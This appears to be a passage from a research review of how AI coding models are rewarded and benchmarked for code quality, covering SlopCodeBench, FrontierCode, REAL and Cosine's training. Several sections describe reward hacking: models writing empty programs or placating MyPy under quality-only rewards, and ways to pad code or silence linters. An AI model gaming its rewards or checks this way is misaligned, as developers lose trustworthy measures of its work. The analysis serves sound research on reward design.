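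In its 2025 study, METR hypothesizes that models trained on automatically checkable rewards do better on automatically checkable work. It is also unclear why code quality improved from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Anthropic may have rewarded quality directly, or the newer model may have written better code because it was more capable.

The same limit applies to any study that examines only finished commercial models. A larger review would measure the defects more precisely, but only a controlled comparison like the one by Yao and colleagues can separate the effect of the tests from that of the rest of the training.

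## Benchmarks that score quality as well as correctness

METR's review required maintainers to read every patch, so repeating it for each new model would take a lot of their time. Two recent benchmarks score quality automatically. SlopCodeBench measures how a program's structure changes as an AI agent (a model that can edit files and run commands on its own) keeps adding features. FrontierCode checks single changes to real projects against criteria that maintainers wrote in advance.

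### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems, split into a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but not the conversation that led to that code. The specifications cover only what a user of the program would see, such as its commands and output. The agent decides how to organise the code and never sees the tests.

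In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for exact text or simple text patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic throughout its first version can pass the first tests as easily as one that keeps this logic in one place, but it will have much more to rewrite when later checkpoints add other languages.

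A single test run can't reveal this difference, because poor structure only causes trouble when someone next changes the code. The repeated discount in the messy ticket function is harmless until the museum changes the discount.

Most course assignments end before that point. A new assignment usually starts from an empty file or fresh starter code, so a student who wrote the discount twice never has to update it. This is fairer to students, since one bad week could otherwise spoil the rest of their course, but it also means they rarely have to deal with their own messy code. JetBrains Academy is a partial exception, because its tasks build up to a finished project. The Qwen Team's training tasks have the same limitation as most assignments, because each one starts from a project that people wrote and the model never has to build on its own earlier repair.

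### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Orlanski and colleagues first give each function a "mass", based on its cyclomatic complexity and its length:

```
mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

structural erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10
                     / mass of all functions
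```

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 16, and four functions of 25 lines with complexity 4 each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. The small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 80 together. Erosion is 160 / 240, or about 0.67. If the agent split the large function into parts with complexity 10 or less, erosion would fall to zero.

The messy ticket function has a complexity of only 4, so its erosion is also zero. Most programs in the student studies probably have zero erosion too, because short exercises rarely need a function with more than ten paths.

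Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

```
verbosity = lines that break a rule or duplicate other code
            / all lines of code
```

The benchmark has 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as storing a value in a variable and using it only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. Here is a small example:

```python
def adult_price(is_member):
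    price = 20
    if is_member:
        price -= 5
    return price

def child_price(is_member):
    price = 10
    if is_member:
        price -= 5
    return price

def family_price(is_member):
    total = 2 * adult_price(is_member) + 2 * child_price(is_member)
    return total
```

This code has 13 non-blank lines. If the tool treats the bodies of the first two functions as copies, 8 lines are duplicated. The line that creates `total` breaks the rule against single-use variables. The verbosity is therefore 9 / 13, or about 0.69.

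Neither measure covers names, comments or whether the design makes sense. A program could score well on both and still be confusing.

### How the code changed over time

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of cases, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some growth is natural in a program that gains features, but erosion is a share, so it rises only if the complex functions grow faster than the rest. The increase in verbosity came almost entirely from duplicated code, while the density of rule violations hardly changed.

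In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line `main` function that used Python's standard library to read the user's options. After eight checkpoints, `main` had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had dropped the library and handled each option by hand, roughly like this:

```python
if option == "--role":
    role = args[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif option.startswith("--role="):
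    role = option[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
elif option == "--scope":
    scope = args[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif option.startswith("--scope="):
    scope = option[len("--scope="):]
    i += 1
```

The real code repeated this pair of branches for seven options, although one small helper function could have handled them all.

Most of the code in the study did not pass all its tests. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196), and no model completed a whole problem without a failure. Each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so an uncorrected mistake also counts against the agent at later checkpoints. Without the repeated tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. The erosion and verbosity figures therefore mostly describe code with at least one functional mistake, unlike those from the studies of students' correct solutions.

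### Comparison with human projects

For a baseline, Orlanski and colleagues ran the same measurements on 473 public Python projects, using up to 30 versions of each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
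| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Human projects also tend to become more verbose, but the agents' code was worse on both measures and declined faster. The rates per step are hard to compare, though, because an agent adds a set of features to a small program at each checkpoint, while two sampled versions of a human project might be a day or several years apart.

The difference in averages is more convincing. It doesn't seem to depend on the human projects being famous, since those with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion. Some of the verbosity rules are based on habits seen in AI-written code, which probably makes the agents look worse on that measure. Erosion doesn't use those rules, and the agents' average was still twice as high.

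### Instructions to write cleaner code

In the ordinary instructions, Orlanski and colleagues told the agent only to solve the task and keep track of the software its program needed. They also tried telling it to write clean, documented code and to avoid things such as huge functions, heavy nesting, single-use variables and unusual precautionary checks.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with all tests passed |
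|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With these instructions, GPT-5.5's code was about as verbose as the average human project and considerably less eroded. The models could evidently write cleaner code than they did by default, as METR had suspected of the models it reviewed. But the instructions name many of the patterns the benchmark counts, so overall maintainability may have improved less than these scores did.

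The code still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Orlanski and colleagues report an average rise of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint and conclude that instructions make the code start out better but don't slow its decline. An exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints when it had the list of things to avoid. A second set of instructions, which told the agent to plan before coding, had a smaller effect on quality.

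The quality instructions may have made code less likely to pass the tests, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 18 checkpoints with the instructions, down from 29 without them, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed just as many checkpoints either way. One possible reason for GPT-5.5's drop is that the instructions discouraged precautionary checks, some of which may have been needed for the hidden tests of error handling. If cleaner code does pass less often, a test-only reward would push models towards messy code.

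### Does messy code make the next step harder?

If it does, test rewards could favour clean code on long tasks. SlopCodeBench offers little support for this. The correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.02 for erosion and −0.04 for duplication. Total code length had a stronger correlation, at −0.21, but a program may be long simply because the problem is hard.

Erosion correlated more strongly with the cost of the next checkpoint, at 0.17. A reward that also penalises effort, as Composer 2's does, might therefore favour cleaner code slightly more than a test-only reward. These correlations combine many problems and models, so they could hide a stronger effect within a single problem.

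The benchmark also includes both Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor started from:

| | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests of core features | 39.8% | 52.6% |
| Passed all tests | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Erosion | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Cursor's training seems to have improved correctness without changing these two measures, even though its reward included code quality. The comparison is confounded, because each model ran in its own company's command-line tool and with different reasoning settings. Cursor may also have improved aspects of the code that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as comments.

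### Maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode

Erosion and verbosity are easy to calculate but don't measure what a particular project's maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The launch version had 150 tasks from 36 projects. The task descriptions are deliberately short, so the agent has to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines.

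Each task has a rubric for grading the patch:

| What the grader checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests; on some tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names used in the patch |
| Existing features, build and style | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files the patch may change and by how much |
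| Code quality | Asks a language model to compare the patch with a written criterion |

The check on the agent's own tests catches tests that wouldn't detect the bug the agent fixed. Suppose the ticket function charges four-year-olds the adult price, and the agent fixes it. A test that a four-year-old pays 10 euros fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it would detect the bug if it returned. A test that a 30-year-old pays 20 euros passes on both versions, so it wouldn't detect the bug. The check is weaker for new features, because any test that calls a new function will fail on code that doesn't have the function yet.

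The scope check discourages agents from rewriting code unrelated to the task. A patch that does this would usually pass ordinary tests as long as everything still worked, but a maintainer would have to review the extra changes.

Some criteria are blockers: a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. Others, often on style or readability, only affect the score. A patch that fails any blocker gets zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. If the blockers on a task were worth 8 points and the other criteria 2, a patch that missed only one blocker would score 0%, and a patch that met every blocker and earned 1 of the other 2 points would score 90%.

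To test a rubric, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then checks that a good but unusual solution doesn't fail. The author also has to write four solutions of different quality and confirm that their scores are in the right order. The maintainers still decide what counts as good, but they have to state their judgement before they see a model's patch.

### Two warnings that look the same

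In one task, from the C++ project jsonschema, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the project. The function adds "warning:" to the text and sends it to standard error, the output channel for error messages.

Some warnings have several lines. The maintainer wants every line to go through the new function, as in this simplified example:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
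              << "Use it only for old schemas.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something more like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for old schemas.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the usual way to write to standard error in C++, so both versions print the same text. But if the maintainers later change `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the preferred version would send the whole message there, while Claude's version would send only the first line and still print the second on the screen. Someone would have to find and fix every warning written this way.

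The rubric makes this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. No test of the program's current output could distinguish the two versions. They would also score almost the same on SlopCodeBench's measures, since Claude's version has no extra branches and no obvious duplication.

Some maintainers might have asked for this change in a comment without rejecting the patch over it. A zero also scores the patch the same as one that doesn't work at all. As in METR's review, counting nearly acceptable patches as failures probably lowers the scores a fair amount.

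### Scores from June to November 2026

The launch version reported scores for three sets of tasks, each of which includes the harder ones:

| Version 1.0, June 2026 | Diamond (50 hardest) | Main (100 hardest) | Extended (all 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6, the best open model | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The same model can therefore look very weak on one set and fairly good on another.

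Cognition later released version 1.1, which gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, introduced a harder set of tasks. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and there are 43% more blockers. The announcement gives scores on both versions:

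| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1, Main |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Many of the new criteria in version 2.0 are about thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the task mentions only one place. A patch that misses the other places is functionally incomplete, even if its code is tidy. The lower scores on version 2.0 therefore don't mean that the models' style got worse.

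OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Sol nearly matches Astra on version 2.0 at a quarter of the price per token.

### Cognition's interest in the results

Cognition sells Devin, an AI coding agent, and trains its own models, including SWE-2. It therefore helps decide what counts as good code on a benchmark that ranks its own products. It keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria or the grading. Epoch AI also publishes the scores for version 1.1, but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

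The published scores show no clear favouritism. SWE-2 does not rank first, and its lead over Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from, was similar on version 1.1 (5.8 points) and version 2.0 (6.2 points). If Cognition had merely tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, its lead would probably have shrunk on the new ones.

### What the rising scores show

The best score on version 1.0 Main was 34.3% in June, and the best score on version 1.1 Main was 54.6% by October. The two versions differ, so the 20-point gap isn't an exact measure of progress. But version 1.1 gives zero to agents that looked up solutions, which can only lower scores, so much of the rise is probably real unless Cognition also relaxed other criteria.

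Comparisons within version 1.1 Main are safer. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports scores of 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53.3% for the later GPT-6 Astra, and of 42.0% for Cognition's earlier SWE-1.7 and 50.0% for SWE-2. However, the newer Grok 4.7 scored slightly lower than Grok 4.6, which scored 48.0%.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean cleaner code, because a patch that doesn't work also gets zero. A model that solves more tasks will score higher even if its style hasn't changed. For example, SWE-2 scored 5.8 points more than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, but it also scored 5.8 points more on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests whether the agent's work does what the task requires. Better correctness alone might explain both gains.

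SlopCodeBench separates the two more clearly:

| Model | Passed all tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

GPT-5.4 passed about as many checkpoints as GPT-5.3-Codex, but its code was much less verbose and much less eroded. Verbosity and erosion both increased somewhat over three versions of Claude Opus. In METR's review of older models, GPT-5 had weaker code quality than Claude, so the ranking of the two companies seems to have reversed, at least on these measures.

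Defects that persist under one training recipe therefore may not persist under the next. As with METR's review, the scores can't show why GPT-5.4's code was cleaner. But model developers have started to advertise improvements in style. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section called "Efficient workflows with cleaner code style".

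## Experiments that add quality to the reward

To isolate the effect of a quality reward, Robeyns and Aitchison trained two copies of each of three small open models and added the reward to only one copy. Quality scores improved for all three models, but the smallest also passed fewer tests.

### Turning defects into a score

Robeyns and Aitchison wrote a library that runs several existing analysers on a Python program, including pylint, MyPy and tools that look for unused code and security flaws. They added their own checks, such as one for code that joins text piece by piece inside a loop. The library therefore covers security, reliability and speed as well as maintainability.

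Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity:

| Severity | Weight | Quality score with one such finding |
|---|---|---|
| Info | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Low | 1 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| High | 5 | 0.17 |
| Critical | 10 | 0.09 |

If *W* is the sum of the weights of all findings in a program, the quality score is:

```
quality = 1 / (1 + W)
```

A program without findings scores 1, and the first few findings lower the score the most. Removing a program's only low-severity finding raises the score by 0.5, while removing one of ten such findings raises it by less than 0.01.

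The full reward also includes the tests and the format of the answer:

```
reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests + 0.5 × quality
```

"Format" is 1 if the answer contains a single well-formed block of code, and "tests" is the share of tests passed. The reward gives quality more weight than correctness.

Robeyns and Aitchison found that the problems in standard coding benchmarks were too simple to separate good code from bad, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 200 new ones. The problems come with starter code for the model to improve. In one, the program must add up the priorities of a list of tasks after a series of updates. Its starter code writes every update to a log file and computes a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of each category name, though the problem requires neither.

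### Better scores, with one loss of correctness

Both copies of each model trained with GRPO. These are their average scores on problems held back from training:

| Model | Quality, without → with the quality reward | Tests passed, without → with the quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

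Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness. That is true of Qwen and Llama, but OLMo passed 29% fewer tests with the quality reward than without it.

OLMo's quality score was 0.073 higher, which added 0.037 to the total reward, and its test score was 0.088 lower, which subtracted 0.026. If its format score was the same, its total reward was about 0.01 higher even though its code worked less often.

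The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and the validation set was probably small because the dataset has only 200 problems. Qwen's large gain in correctness and OLMo's loss could both be partly due to chance.

### Which code people preferred

A model can raise its score without writing better code, so Robeyns and Aitchison also had experts compare pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, shown in random order and without labels. The experts judged the quality-trained model's solution to be of higher quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%), a result very unlikely to be due to chance.

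Some of the published examples show a clear difference. One task is to add up the cost of a shopping list. In simplified form, the model trained without the quality reward wrote this loop:

```python
for item in basket:
    found = False
    if item in prices:
        found = True
        price = prices[item]
        total += price
```

The quality-trained model left out the variable that nothing uses:

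```python
for item in basket:
    if item in prices:
        total += prices[item]
```

Other defects remained after training. One program from the quality-trained model computes a hash of its data but never uses the hash, perhaps because the starter code did something similar. Another imports the `math` library without using it. The analysers check for unused code, so both defects should have lowered the reward.

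The evaluators may also have preferred some solutions because they worked. Qwen's quality-trained copy passed more tests. In one published pair of solutions, the other copy's code sorts a list before counting the items that are out of order, so it always counts zero. The result is still better evidence than the analyser's score alone, but it covers only Qwen, not Llama, whose quality score improved much less, or OLMo.

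### When a program that does nothing earns more

The formula can rank a useless program above a correct one. Here is a complete Python program that does nothing:

```python
"""Calculate museum ticket prices."""
```

An empty program is well formatted, passes no tests and triggers no analyser findings, so it gets a reward of 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70. A correct program with a single medium-severity finding gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14, or about 0.64. If a GRPO group contained four programs of each kind, the empty ones would get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1.

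Here is how the formula ranks several answers to the ticket task:

| Program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, no findings | 1.00 |
| Charges 18-year-olds the child price, no findings | 0.94 |
| Correct, one low-severity finding | 0.75 |
| Does nothing, no findings | 0.70 |
| Correct, one medium-severity finding | 0.64 |
| Correct, one critical finding | 0.55 |

The second row is probably the more realistic danger, because a model that can already write code will seldom submit an empty program for GRPO to reinforce, but will often write tidy code with a small mistake. The program in the second row fails one of the five tests and loses only 0.06, while the correct program in the third row loses 0.25 for a minor defect.

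Qwen and Llama evidently didn't learn to write empty programs, since they passed at least as many tests with the quality reward as without it. Most of their code was also clean enough to get a higher reward than an empty program if it was correct. That takes a quality score above 0.4, and Qwen averaged 0.766 even without the quality reward. We would expect OLMo's lower correctness if it had sacrificed working code for a better quality score, but Robeyns and Aitchison don't show any of its programs, so we can't tell whether it did.

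### REAL: tests combined with program analysis

The test-only models trained by Yao and colleagues were controls for REAL, their method of rewarding quality and correctness together. REAL's quality reward is simpler than Robeyns and Aitchison's, at 1 if the analyser finds no issues and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of the quality reward and the share of tests passed, or −1 if the code doesn't run.

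In early experiments on a security dataset, Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone. The model learned to produce empty code or only comments, which contain no security flaws. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

They later compared all three rewards on their 519 algorithmic problems, using MyPy as the analyser:

| Model and reward | Passed all tests | No MyPy issues | Both |
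|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 billion, quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 billion, tests and quality | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7 billion, quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion, tests and quality | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality reward alone, the smallest model wrote code that passed MyPy on all but one of the 519 problems, but it solved only 23 of them, down from 102 before training. It may have learned to write trivial programs, as in the early experiments. The share of problems the largest model solved fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%. It could already solve most of the problems, so adding the type information that MyPy checks was probably an easy way to earn the reward while still solving them.

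With the combined reward, the largest model solved as many problems as it did after test-only training, and the share of its programs without MyPy issues was six times as high. The model with 3 billion parameters, which is not in the table, solved three fewer problems than with tests alone, but the share of its programs without issues rose from 14.6% to 92.7%.

Other methods also improved quality, but at some cost to correctness. Telling the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to write maintainable code raised the share of its programs without issues from 15.8% to only 23.1%. Training it to imitate good solutions raised the share to 86.9%, but it then solved only 52.6% of the problems. Kadam points out, though, that imitation led to more working programs than REAL did on the broad security benchmark (86.6% against 75.6%).

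REAL also prevented the damage that test-only training did to database code. With the combined reward, the largest model avoided detected SQL injection flaws in all 85 tasks, compared with only 5 after test-only training, and its programs passed the tests only slightly less often (85.9% compared with 87.1%). The smallest model seems to have learned to write safe queries before correct ones. In one example, a search for hotel rooms by price, it first stopped pasting the user's input into the query and only later changed an incorrect "and" between the conditions to "or".

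### What a perfect MyPy score leaves out

Yao and colleagues used the same analyser to reward the models and to evaluate them, and they didn't ask people to compare the code. The 92.3% therefore shows that the model learned to satisfy MyPy, which is much narrower than writing maintainable code. Suppose we change only the first line of the messy ticket function:

```python
def ticket_price(a: int, b: bool) -> int:
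```

The line now declares the types of the inputs and the result, so MyPy reports no errors. The function earns REAL's full reward, even though it still has the unused variable, duplicated discount and meaningless names. The clean ticket function doesn't declare any types, so it would earn only half the reward.

Type declarations help people who read or change the code, so adding them improves it. But the published results don't separate missing declarations from other issues, and much of the jump from 15% to 92% could come from adding declarations alone.

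Robeyns and Aitchison's analyser combines many tools, so a high score is harder to get. It would flag the unused variable in the messy function, for example. But it is biased towards short programs, because *W* is a sum over the whole program with no adjustment for length, and a shorter program has fewer chances to lose points. Robeyns and Aitchison report that the quality reward made code shorter on average, and present this as a benefit. It often is, as in the shopping example, but a model can also shorten a program by leaving out something the program needs. Kadam cites an experiment by Skopin and Kotelnikov in which penalties from static analysis, used alone, pushed small models towards shorter answers.

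Dividing by length creates the opposite problem. Pylint's overall score depends on the number of warnings per statement. A program with one ordinary warning scores 8 out of 10 if it has five statements and 9.5 if it has twenty. A model trained on this score could raise it by padding its code with harmless statements.

### Quality credit only for working code

Developers can block empty programs by giving credit for quality only if every test passes. With the weights of Robeyns and Aitchison, the reward would become:

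```
reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests + 0.5 × quality   (all tests pass)
reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests                   (any test fails)
```

The reward then falls from 0.70 to 0.20 for the empty program and from 0.94 to 0.44 for the tidy program with the wrong price for 18-year-olds. Correct programs keep their rewards. Even a messy program gets more than 0.5 if it is correct and well formatted, and a program that fails a test always gets less than 0.5.

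JetBrains Academy and FrontierCode already withhold credit for quality in a similar way. Masud and colleagues recommend the approach for training and cite Posterior-GRPO as an example, which rewards a model for good reasoning only if the resulting code is correct. Neither Robeyns and Aitchison nor Yao and colleagues tried the approach for code quality, so their experiments don't show whether it would have prevented OLMo's loss of correctness.

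The condition does not stop a model from gaming the analyser with working code. The messy ticket function with its new first line passes every test, so it would still receive REAL's full quality reward. A model could also learn to write uninformative descriptions, such as "This function does the calculation", or to add comments that make the linter ignore a line. Developers can remove such comments before running the analyser, but they have to anticipate each trick.

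It also gives no protection against mistakes that the tests miss, because a tidy function with such a mistake gets full marks for both correctness and quality.

On hard tasks, the model may get no feedback on quality, because none of its attempts pass the tests. It would then learn to write clean code only from tasks it can already solve, and might not do so on harder ones.

Training can also penalize a correct solution when most of the others are cleaner. Suppose six of eight solutions are correct and clean, one is correct with a medium-severity finding, and one fails every test. The average reward is about 0.86, and the solution with the finding falls below it, with an advantage of about −0.78. Training therefore makes that solution less likely, which is the purpose of a quality reward. But if the finding comes from a cautious habit that helps on harder tasks, the model may start to fail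 some of those tasks.

### Linter scores and rubrics

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) describes another reward that combines unit-test results with findings from the linter Ruff. Like the two rewards above, it is a weighted sum, so developers have to choose the weights carefully to keep tidy but broken code from scoring too well.

A linter reward can even lead to more correct code than a test reward, at least for models that rarely pass the tests. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on two diffusion models, which write code by gradually filling in masked text. One model, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark after training on scores from the linter pylint and 53.9% after training on test results. But a reward that checked only whether the answer contained any code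 led to 65.2%, so most of the advantage had little to do with quality. The test reward was weak because nearly all attempts on the hard training problems failed. The second model, Dream-Coder, gained less than two points from the pylint reward. The experiment measured only correctness, so it doesn't show whether either model's code became cleaner.

Unlike a linter, which applies the same rules to every project, a rubric can include requirements that matter only in one project, such as using an existing function. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a project and write a list of weighted criteria for solving a particular problem. GPT-5 then judged whether each patch met them, without running any code. The criteria cover whether the patch meets the requirements in the problem description, whether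 it changes more than necessary, and whether it includes cheats, such as weakening existing tests.

Raghavendra and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the patches, the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests 54.2% of the time, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 49.0% for a choice based on tests that Claude wrote.

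Grading with the rubrics also raised objections to some patches that had passed the tests. GPT-5 classified these objections for a sample of 100 tasks and rated 54% as useful. Most of the useful ones concerned a missed cause or an unusual case that the patch didn't handle, so they were about correctness more than style. GPT-5 rated the other 46% as redundant, wrong or too specific about how to fix the problem. A reward based on such a rubric would often penalise good solutions for differing from the one the rubric's writer had in mind. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't train a model on their rubrics, and they list reward hacking among the problems to solve before doing so.

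*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a rubric-based reward for software agents. The rubric covers which files the agent should change and what kind of edit it should make, but also whether it repeats useless checks or takes too many steps. The score therefore partly measures how efficiently the agent works rather than how easy its code is to maintain.

Writers of rubrics can look for loopholes before a model finds them. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues asked the AI agent Devin to invent ways of cheating each rubric, and human authors tried as well. This helps, but a model in training makes thousands of attempts, and training reinforces whichever ones succeed. Kadam also searched but found no well-documented study that had trained a model with rewards from a learned judge of readability and maintainability, such as those in *Themis*, and then measured the results with independent tools.

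### What Cognition and Cosine say about their models

Some companies say they already train commercial models on code quality. Cognition says in *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) that it taught the model to write clean, maintainable code, not just code that passes tests. It mentions less wordy output and fewer unnecessary `try`–`catch` blocks, which handle errors. Senior engineers and open-source maintainers helped provide good examples. According to TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second*, the training combined ordinary tests with rubrics and grading by AI agents. Cognition's announcement gives figures for speed and success on SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of programming tasks, but none for code quality.

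Cosine, which also makes AI coding agents, gives more detail about Lumen Outpost, a model it trained from the open model Kimi K2.6. In Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026), the company lists four things that lower the reward even if the code works:

- needless complexity, such as deep nesting
- new code that duplicates something the project already has
- unused variables, imports and other dead code
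- departures from the project's usual patterns

Cosine gives a higher reward for small patches and for reusing existing code. It grades each change together with the surrounding project, because a function that looks fine alone may duplicate another one elsewhere. Cosine says that copying a function is often the easiest way to pass a test, and it designed its penalties to make that a bad strategy. It doesn't publish the reward's weights or say whether a patch that fails its tests can still earn credit for quality.

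Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026) gives these results for Slop-Bench, the company's own test of code quality:

| Model | Slop-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Lumen Outpost | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% |

Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher than the model it started from. Cosine also calls this an improvement of about 28%, because 5.6 is 28% of 19.8.

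The comparison with Kimi K2.6 is useful because Cosine knows exactly which training it added. But Cosine designed both the reward and the benchmark, and part of the score comes from a language model's judgement. As with REAL, the model may have learned to satisfy the measure more than to write maintainable code. The gain also can't be attributed to the quality penalties alone, because according to Cosine's *Introducing Lumen Outpost*, the model was trained at the same time to handle less common programming languages and to communicate better.

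Cosine reports one possible drawback. Lumen Outpost did better than Kimi K2.6 overall on a separate benchmark of mostly specialised languages, but its score for COBOL, an old language still common in banking, fell from 70.8% to 68.8%. Cosine suspects that its training favoured a modern style of code that doesn't suit COBOL. The drop is small and may be due to chance. If Cosine is right, rewarding good style in one language made the model slightly worse at writing working code in another.

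## A review that re-tested the techniques on equal terms

Narrow evaluations like those of REAL and Lumen Outpost are common, according to Kadam's review. The review covers 628 studies from July 2021 to October 2026 on making model-written code more maintainable, faster or more secure. Kadam also re-ran many of the techniques on the same models and tasks. Training on quality greatly reduced the number of issues that analysers found but hardly changed how a language model or human raters judged the code.

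### What the studies measured

Only 70 of the 628 studies (11%) measured any quality other than the one they targeted. A study of how to make code more secure, for example, usually didn't check whether the code had become harder to read. Of the 124 studies of training methods, 15 measured another quality.

Correctness got more attention, with 84% of the studies measuring it. Some studies test several techniques, so Kadam counted 737 results in total. The targeted quality improved in 561 of them, and this is what happened to correctness in those cases:

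| Correctness | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 257 | 46% |
| No clear change | 51 | 9% |
| Differed between settings | 65 | 12% |
| Fell | 27 | 5% |
| Not reported | 161 | 29% |

Correctness clearly fell in only one success out of twenty, but in more than a quarter of them readers can't tell whether it fell. The counts are rough. A language model extracted them from the papers and Kadam reviewed them, but a second person who checked a sample disagreed about the direction of an effect 21% of the time.

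Kadam also collected cases where an automatic score was misleading. In one user study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the checks of the analyser CodeQL. In another experiment, practically empty output got a perfect score on a common maintainability index.

### The same number of calls

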